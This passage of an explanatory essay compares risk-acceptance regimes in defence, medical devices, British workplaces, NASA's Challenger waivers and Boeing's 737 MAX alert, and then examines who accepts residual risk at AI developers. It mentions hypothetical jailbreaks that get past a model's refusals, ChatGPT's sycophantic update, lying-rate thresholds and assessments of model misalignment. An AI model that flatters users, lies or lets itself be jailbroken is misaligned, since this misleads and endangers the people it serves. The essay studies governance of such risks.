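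A company that sets its own criteria might set them low. European law limits this by requiring makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent body also reviews the maker's evidence before sale, a check that ISO 14971 alone would not provide.

### British workplaces: reasonable practicability

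British law gives employers no procedure for avoiding liability by formally accepting a risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect their workers, and members of the public affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty is the legal basis of the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A signed acceptance might help to show what the employer considered, but it is not a defence in itself.

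The test comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

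Suppose 20 people work beside a machine that gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in a year. A guard would remove the danger for the machine's remaining ten years, preventing an expected 20 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 deaths. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guard is worth about £20,000 at that year's prices. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any guard that cost more.

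Gross disproportion raises the figure. The law sets no multiplier, but the HSE has suggested up to three for risks to workers and up to ten for high risks to the public. With a multiplier of three, the employer would have to buy a guard costing £60,000 but could probably refuse one costing £500,000. Employers seldom need to do this calculation because inspectors first ask whether they have followed established good practice, but AI developers have less established practice to follow.

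The HSE also published numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of death for a worker | Above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable |
| Yearly chance of death for a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable |
| Either of these | Below about 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable |
| A single accident killing 50 people or more | More often than once in 5,000 years is intolerable |

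Between the upper and lower limits, an employer may carry on only after doing everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Above the upper limit, the activity has to stop or change whatever the expense, barring exceptional circumstances. The figures are guidelines, not law. They are stricter for the public than for workers, who have at least some choice and some pay in return. Unlike the American matrix, the last figure distinguishes an accident that kills one person from one that kills 50.

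The Osprey shows how much the choice of system matters. Suppose a crew member flies 250 hours a year and every catastrophic gear failure is fatal. At the Navy's upper estimate, the gears alone give the crew member about a 1 in 540 chance of dying each year, which is over the HSE's limit for workers. At the observed rate, the chance is about 1 in 1,070, just under the limit before counting the job's other dangers. In the American system, a rating of Serious means only that a program executive officer and the users' representative have to agree. British guidelines do not bind the American military, however, and combat aircraft are a special case.

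### Who decides, who sets the limit and whether benefit counts

| | American weapons | Medical devices | British workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official whose rank depends on the risk, with users agreeing to the worst ones | The maker, under criteria from its top management | The employer, subject to inspectors and the courts |
| Does a regulator set the limit? | No; the department sets its own rating scale, and the right official can accept even a High risk | Not in ISO 14971; outside reviewers may reject the maker's judgment | Yes, as guidelines, above the legal duty to reduce risk |
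| Does benefit count? | Not in the rating, but the accepter can consider the mission | Yes, but only benefit to health | Mostly no; the test compares the risk with the cost of reducing it |

The most important difference for AI may be how each system treats benefit. When the Osprey returned to flight, the Navy called it critical to the country's interests, and under the matrix an official can accept almost any risk for a reason like that. A British employer might justify running a factory because its product is useful, but normally cannot use that reason to avoid fitting a cheap guard.

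Suppose an AI company wants to release a popular model with a jailbreak that a £200,000 filter would largely block. Under the military rules, someone senior enough would have to accept the risk, and that person could decide that the launch mattered more. Under the medical rules, the company could not weigh the model's benefits against the jailbreak until it had shown that a filter was impracticable. The British test would compare the filter's cost with the harm it would prevent, and a company spending hundreds of millions on the model would struggle to argue that £200,000 was grossly disproportionate unless that harm was very small.

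## What goes wrong when known defects are formally accepted?

A decision to accept a known defect can be a bad one even when the right official signs it. In 1983 NASA formally accepted a weak joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and in 1986 a joint of that type failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger, killing all seven people on board. In 2017 Boeing decided not to fix a broken cockpit alert on most of its 737 MAX aircraft, and it told neither the airlines nor the regulator until one of those aircraft had crashed. Official inquiries obtained the paperwork and questioned the people involved, so outsiders can reconstruct much of the record of each acceptance.

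### NASA waives the need for a backup

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. At each "field joint", where two cases met, two rubber O-rings held in the burning gas, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, although Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

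In November 1980 NASA put the shuttle's booster joint in category 1R, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The 1 meant that a failure could kill the crew, and the R meant that the part had a backup. According to the same entry, nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its maximum. The shuttle flew five times under that classification. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not count on the backup O-ring, and on 17 December they changed the joint's category to 1.

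NASA required most shuttle systems to survive a failure and still end the mission safely, so a joint without a backup needed a waiver. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the technical case for one. He cited leak tests, burst tests, trial firings and the good record of the Titan rocket, which had a similar joint with one ring. But Titan's tightly fitted insulation kept much of the gas away from its ring, while the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them. McIntosh also cited a test suggesting that the second ring would stay in place, which contradicted the reason for the waiver.

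L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. He remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Glynn Lunney, the shuttle programme's manager, had also approved the waiver, assuming that the second ring would work most of the time. Both men had a smaller risk in mind than the loss of vehicle and crew described in the waiver.

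### A launch constraint lifted six times

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it began eroding them in flight, engineers calculated that the erosion could be at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm) deep, and showed in a laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. From 1984 NASA accepted the damage because of that 5% margin. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into the first ring of a nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster, and also damaged the second ring.

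Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded that July by imposing a launch constraint. Marshall defined this as a block on further flights until engineers had fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. But Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that his team checked each time whether the latest damage was within their experience and whether the earlier tests still justified flying. This standard was much easier to meet than the constraint's own, because damage could recur on every flight and still be within their experience.

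Mulloy tried to fix the nozzle joint by having its sealing rings tested at a higher air pressure before launch. But the test could blow holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% when Marshall raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% when it raised the pressure to 200. Mulloy agreed under questioning that the holes were the main cause of the erosion and that the test was one cause of the holes.

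The constraint did not cover the field joints, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger. Mulloy explained that the first ring in those joints had always sealed, even when damaged. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, Mulloy should have doubted it for the field joint too.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol gave 17 reasons for closing this one, though his team was still looking for a repair. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the idea of closing it, but on 23 January 1986 staff at Marshall mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Challenger took off five days later. Mulloy considered the constraint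 still in force and waived, but there was no record of a waiver for that flight.

### Who knew before the launch

Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston but did not. The Rogers Commission found that three senior people in the launch decision knew nothing of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. They were Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich, by then the programme's manager; and Gene Thomas, the launch director.

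They also did not know that Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the evening before because of the cold. Thiokol at first advised NASA to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol's management then overruled its engineers and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report the dispute to Aldrich.

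Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters officials in August 1985 on every case of O-ring damage so far. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the briefing also included a recommendation that it was safe to keep flying.

Evidence about cold was also available, but managers left out the flights without O-ring damage. On the eve of the launch, they compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. Across all flights, damage occurred on all four at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (about −1°C).

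The 1983 waiver is the acceptance that covered the joint that failed. It can be set against the seven fields of an acceptance record:

| Field | What the 1983 waiver rested on | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The second ring might not seal if the first one leaked | Correct, but later problem reports still gave the joint an R |
| Evidence | Titan's record, laboratory tests, trial firings | Titan's joint was different, and nobody had considered the effect of cold on the rings |
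| Remaining risk | Loss of mission, vehicle and crew | Severity but no probability |
| Measures in place | A leak test before flight | NASA later raised the test pressure, which probably made the damage more common |
| Named accepter | Weeks | Senior enough, but he thought the booster was among the least of his worries |
| Reason | McIntosh's technical case | Part of it contradicted the decision to remove the R |
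| Conditions and expiry | No expiry date in the commission's account | Worsening damage did not force a new decision at Weeks's level |

### Boeing's silent alert

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure it, and an alert should appear in the cockpit if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment, but in July 2015 Boeing's software supplier, while correcting a different fault, made it depend on an optional display that fewer than 20% of the aircraft had. Boeing tested and accepted the new software without noticing this.

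Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, Boeing's systems engineers, pilots and crew operations specialists reviewed the problem and decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe. They concluded that the repair could wait for a software update in 2020, when a larger version of the MAX was due. An "authorized representative", a Boeing employee who does some of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) work on its behalf, agreed.

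Boeing maintained that it had "followed its standard process", in a statement reprinted in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. It also said that senior leaders took no part in the review and did not hear of the problem until after the first crash (Aviation Today, 2019). Boeing said this to defend its leaders, but it also means that the company's process let specialists leave a standard feature broken for about three years without telling them.

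In October 2017 a Boeing employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots what they might be missing. A colleague suggested a less urgent kind of notice, since the problem was not considered a safety issue. Boeing drafted that notice but never sent it. In August 2018 Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working, although the company had known for a year that this was wrong.

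On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. One of its angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors was wrong by 21 degrees, and flight-control software that relied on the sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. By then about 200 aircraft were flying without a working AOA disagree alert. Boeing told the FAA about the fault in the alert only after the crash. The House committee's account places this before a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines on 6 November, while AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) places it after an FAA directive of 7 November. Airlines had to infer the fault from the bulletin, which listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor "if AOA indicator option is installed". Boeing explained the fault publicly in May 2019, after press reports. According to TribLive, the FAA said that telling operators sooner would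 have helped to reduce or eliminate possible confusion.

The alert probably would not have saved the aircraft. Boeing designed it to give pilots extra information, not to prompt any particular action, and an FAA review board concluded in February 2019 that its absence was not an unsafe condition. But Indonesian investigators found that the crew lost information that would have helped them understand what was happening. A working alert might have been most useful the day before, when another crew landed the same aircraft safely with the same bad sensor, because it could have pointed the mechanics to the part that needed replacing.

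Even if Boeing was right about safety when it accepted the risk, it also needed the FAA's permission to depart from a requirement, which it had not asked for. The FAA's acting head told the committee in July 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one, whether or not safety required it.

| Field | Boeing's decision of 2017 | What was missing or wrong |
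|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The alert works only with the optional display | Correct, but recorded in a report that went only to the supplier |
| Evidence | Boeing's tests and the specialists' review | Adequate on the fault itself |
| Remaining risk | No adverse effect on safety | Defensible, but it ignored the breach of the approved design |
| Measures in place | Other cockpit alerts, such as those for airspeed and altitude | Pilots did not know that they had to do without this one |
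| Named accepter | A group of specialists and the authorized representative | No individual named in the published accounts; neither senior leaders nor the FAA knew |
| Reason | A software update was due in 2020 anyway | Weak: after the crash, the repair took 103 days from new specifications to FAA approval |
| Conditions and expiry | Repair in 2020 | A date, but no limit on how many more faulty aircraft Boeing could deliver |

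### Normalization of deviance

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall center, summarises the case against the managers at Marshall and Thiokol, which is that they knew or should have known the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began studying the Challenger accident, but she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, including those for granting waivers.

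Vaughan called this failure the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation see something unexpected, study it, and find a respectable reason to carry on. When nothing terrible happens, they come to expect it, and they judge the next deviation against the new standard. At Marshall, any O-ring damage was at first a surprise. Later it was acceptable below a calculated limit, and when damage exceeded that limit, managers blamed the leak test and kept flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the players think the next turn is safer.

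Managers largely followed the rules, as Vaughan found, but Marshall did break the one about reporting launch constraints. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents, with little agreement about which applied. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring Marshall to report most flight safety problems to Houston. A manager could therefore obey most of the rules and still leave his superiors uninformed. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, its investigators blamed the organisation more than the Rogers Commission had, partly at Vaughan's urging, according to NASA's own history (NASA, 2006).

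Her theory fits Boeing less well, because Boeing's specialists made one decision about one fault, and their standards did not visibly slip from month to month. In both cases, though, people could follow a procedure and think that this settled the matter. The MAX's former chief project engineer told House staff that defining, delivering and certifying the aircraft had "determined" it to be safe.

### Is formal acceptance itself to blame?

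Formal acceptance arguably contributed to the Challenger accident. Without the 1983 waiver, NASA's rules would have kept the shuttle on the ground until the booster joint had a reliable backup. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer at the time, said he would have insisted on an immediate redesign if he had known about the joint in 1982. Signed documents can also discourage further questions. William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had opposed it. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, partly because he had seen a signed Thiokol document indicating that the cold would not matter much.

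But the joint flew five times before anyone signed a waiver, labeled as having a backup that nobody could verify. Removing the R from the label and asking for a waiver at least put the danger in writing. If NASA had banned waivers, its managers would have had a strong reason to keep the R. Challenger's last flight also had less formal acceptance than the six before it, because the constraint was no longer in the tracking system. And if Boeing had formally asked to deliver aircraft without the alert, it would have had to tell the FAA.

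The more convincing explanation is that the acceptances were badly made, though in different ways. Weak evidence accounts for much of the Challenger disaster but little of Boeing's conduct, since the FAA later agreed with Boeing about safety. In both cases the wrong people decided. Mulloy lifted a constraint he had imposed himself, and Boeing's specialists settled a matter that belonged partly to the regulator. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F advice, and Lucas that he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. People tend to say such things after a disaster, but a launch director who knows about a danger can at least act on it. Rank alone would not have been enough, as Weeks's signature shows, so the American military's rule that senior officials must accept the worst risks helps only if those officials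 understand what they are signing.

Inquiries also follow accidents, so they are a poor guide to how often acceptance goes well. Every shuttle part without a backup needed a waiver unless NASA had exempted it, and most such parts never failed. A fair test would compare cases where accepting similar faults turned out well and badly, which neither inquiry set out to do.

Repeatedly renewing the acceptance of a known defect was harmful at NASA because six safe flights made a seventh look reasonable. Renewing an acceptance is sensible if someone brings new evidence and someone else has the power to say no, but Mulloy's reviews relied heavily on the safe return of earlier flights. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a known jailbreak. Six months without a reported injury is weak evidence of safety if nobody dangerous has tried the jailbreak yet, just as a run of launches in mild weather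 was weak evidence that a launch near freezing would be safe.

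## Who accepts the remaining risk at AI developers?

L. Michael Weeks signed NASA's waiver for the shuttle's booster joint, so investigators knew whom to question. The largest AI developers have also written down who decides whether to release a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. But neither company's policy names anyone to accept the risk of ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or gives them bad medical advice.

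### OpenAI's chain of decision

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping them carry out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches "High", and during development too if it reaches "Critical". In the "Critical" case, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

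Suppose that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which would put it at High. Testers find a jailbreak that gets past its refusals, although a separate monitoring system catches most people who use it. The decision to release the model would then go through five steps:

1. Staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior employees from different parts of the company. The group determines that the model has reached High.
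2. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which someone could cause severe harm with the model, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The jailbreak belongs here.
3. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
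4. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks".
5. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework also limits the group's power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, can reject its recommendation or decide without its participation, and OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster". Altman or his delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

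OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it also promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them. These commitments would fill several fields of an acceptance record. However, OpenAI does not promise to disclose when the chief executive has overruled the group, which is when outsiders would most want to read his reasons.

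OpenAI can release a modest update without a new Safeguards Report if an existing report already addresses the risks. This saves a lot of unnecessary work when little has changed, but somebody has to notice if the update has weakened a safeguard the old report relied on.

### An acceptance test without a stated limit

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for AI models. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control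 over a model.

The second framework includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination". Staff place the model in one of several tiers based on its capabilities, consider how well the safeguards work, and add a safety margin in case they have underestimated the danger. For example, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not release the model until further safeguards lower it to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

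This is a good rule, and it comes close to the "reason" and "conditions" fields of an acceptance record. But OpenAI does not state how much residual risk is acceptable. The tiers describe abilities, so they can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but not whether either is safe enough to release. OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation. The person who accepts the risk therefore has a lot of say over what counts as acceptable.

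OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight". The framework does not say whether they can block a release. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides, so the chief executive in San Francisco still accepts the risk. The Irish directors might be able to block a release anyway, because their company is responsible for complying with the EU code, but OpenAI has not said whether they can.

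### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. Each report describes what could go catastrophically wrong, what protections are in place and how much risk is left. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the argument, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

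Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer review the report and decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They must then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk other companies' models already pose.

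Requiring two people to approve is a safeguard only if the second is willing to refuse. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a junior compliance manager could, but also has a large stake in the company's success. The officer's duties also conflict, because the same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting employees complain to others, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

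Anthropic requires more explanation from the people who accept the risk than OpenAI does. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted final report, so a fairly large and well-informed group would see a weak reason.

But the two people who accept the risk at Anthropic have more discretion than they used to, because the company's policy now settles less in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that the world could be less safe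 if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on.

Anthropic does not publish one of these reports with every model. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it can release a slightly better model between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant releases, although the public may not see the reasoning until months later.

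### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. An "appropriate" governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. An earlier version, from February 2025, listed three councils, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of such bodies, but did not say which would decide in a given case.

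Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards, then make a written recommendation for release. They must argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh any residual risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who accepts | Who can overrule |
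|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, using staff reports | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff specialists | Staff draft the report; internal and some outside reviewers comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive notice, and must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
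| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff, in a safety case | Staff, through the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | No further step described |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff, before and after adding safeguards | Staff, in writing | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The board has general oversight |

Meta and xAI fit the table less neatly. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), experts and company leaders from several disciplines help assess the risk, and the result largely determines what happens next. Meta would stop developing a model with a critical risk, withhold one with a high risk, and consider releasing one with a moderate risk. This leaves the leaders less discretion than OpenAI's framework does, provided that they don't give in to the temptation to rate a high risk as moderate, which also exists in weapons programmes.

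xAI put a number on what it would accept. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a "risk acceptance criterion" that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. For loss of control, the criterion was a rate of lying below one in two on a test of honesty called MASK. Both criteria are easy for an outsider to check, which is a real advantage. But a model that lied 40% of the time would pass the second one, and a person who wants a dangerous answer can ask 20 times. The company also planned to designate a "risk owner" for each type of danger, whose job was to reduce the risk. NIST's risk owner has the authority to accept it as well.

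Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues compared 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate.

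These scores measure what companies have written, so a company with good practices but a vague policy would score badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have also issued new documents since the study. Still, the missing limits are a serious gap. American military officials who accept a risk receive a hazard rating on a common scale, while most executives who accept risks at AI companies have no comparable rating.

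### Nobody named for ordinary failures

A single jailbreak can create risks of very different severity. If it makes a model answer almost anything, a terrorist could use it to ask about pathogens, and a fraudster could use it to write convincing letters to pensioners. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would assess the first risk, and the chief executive would accept or refuse it. The second risk is much more likely, but it is far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm, so the framework doesn't require anyone to accept it.

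Both companies acknowledge this limit. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so the worst risks would get enough attention. In 2025 it moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and its published guidelines for how models should behave. Anthropic leaves concerns other than catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. These rules cover what users may do and how models should behave, but they don't establish who may release a model that breaks them.

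Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which are still listed in its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), describe how it would respond to a new jailbreak. Staff would retrain the filters that screen the model's conversations. If they couldn't fix the problem immediately, they could adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules and refer difficult cases to human reviewers. The filters and the instructions are compensating controls. The plans do not specify who could decide to leave the jailbreak unfixed, or for how long.

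In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release, but that its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company admitted that the decision to release it had been wrong, but referred to the people who made that decision only as "we". It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as sycophancy as possible reasons to stop one. This was a sensible reform, but OpenAI still did not tell the public the name or title of the person who gives that approval.

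Google DeepMind has come closer to covering ordinary failures, because it has had a senior body responsible for some harms well short of catastrophe. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini model describes reviews by this body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which also set targets for tests in areas such as child safety.

The other companies may well have internal rules for this, since a large company is unlikely to launch products without settling who can approve them. Sending every small fault to the chief executive would be wasteful. The American military lets the manager who runs a programme accept its Medium and Low risks. An AI company could likewise give the authority to accept lesser risks to a specific job, such as head of product safety, and publish which job holds it.

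### How good is the accepters' evidence?

Mulloy's team at NASA sent its superiors overly reassuring reports, and the people at the top relied on them. Anthropic's Risk Reports offer a rare chance to check for the same problem at an AI company, because outsiders have read some of them in private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of the February and August 2026 reports.

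In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had already published the report by then, so its own reviewers and the people who accepted the risk had let through an argument that an outside reader found inadequate. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

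The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so Anthropic was openly arguing that it could accept failures it had already found. The report also includes a review of this assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

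The dispute in August was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The company's policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The public report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

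METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

A difference of 0.03 is trivial as a measurement, but it can determine whether Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. The review is mandatory when the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report has significant redactions. If the company judges that the model is just below the threshold, the review is optional. In this case, METR was reviewing the section anyway, so the judgment did not prevent outsiders from examining it.

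On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with the caveat that the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

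METR's criticism in November matters less for the people who accepted the risk than for everyone else. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for approving the report and had access to the private version, including its doubts. The public got a firmer statement than the private analysis supported, which makes the decision harder for outsiders to judge. The shuttle programme's situation was worse, because there the senior officials were the ones who did not know.

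Redactions also limit what readers can check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, so readers have an informed outsider's conclusions but cannot check them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing. However, they worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

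### Should accepters choose their own advisers?

Altman or his delegate appoints the people who advise on whether a model is safe enough, and can decline to reappoint them a year later. An adviser who wants to stay in the group has a reason to avoid raising objections, especially just before a launch. Altman, as chief executive, also has more to gain from a release than almost anyone. NIST bars a system's owner from accepting its risk because of this kind of conflict. At NASA, a technical authority who disagrees with a decision can force it up a level, but at OpenAI a disagreement goes to the chief executive and may stop there. The board can step in, but the framework does not require anyone to tell the board that the advisers objected.

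There is still a good case for leaving the decision with one executive. A chief executive can delay a launch, move staff to a repair and give up the revenue. An independent committee could only ask for these things. One person is also easier to hold responsible. Boeing's specialists decided as a group that the missing cockpit alert could wait, so no individual had to defend the decision. If OpenAI's advisers had a veto, the chief executive could blame them for not using it to stop a bad release.

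On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An advisory group would be unlikely to do that on its own authority. But a pause that depends on the chief executive can end when he changes his mind.

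The two positions are easier to combine than they look, because the objection is mainly about who chooses the advisers, not about whether a single executive decides. Anthropic has gone some way towards separating the choice of advisers from the decision itself. Under version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a problem before it reaches a report, though Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could presumably drop it.

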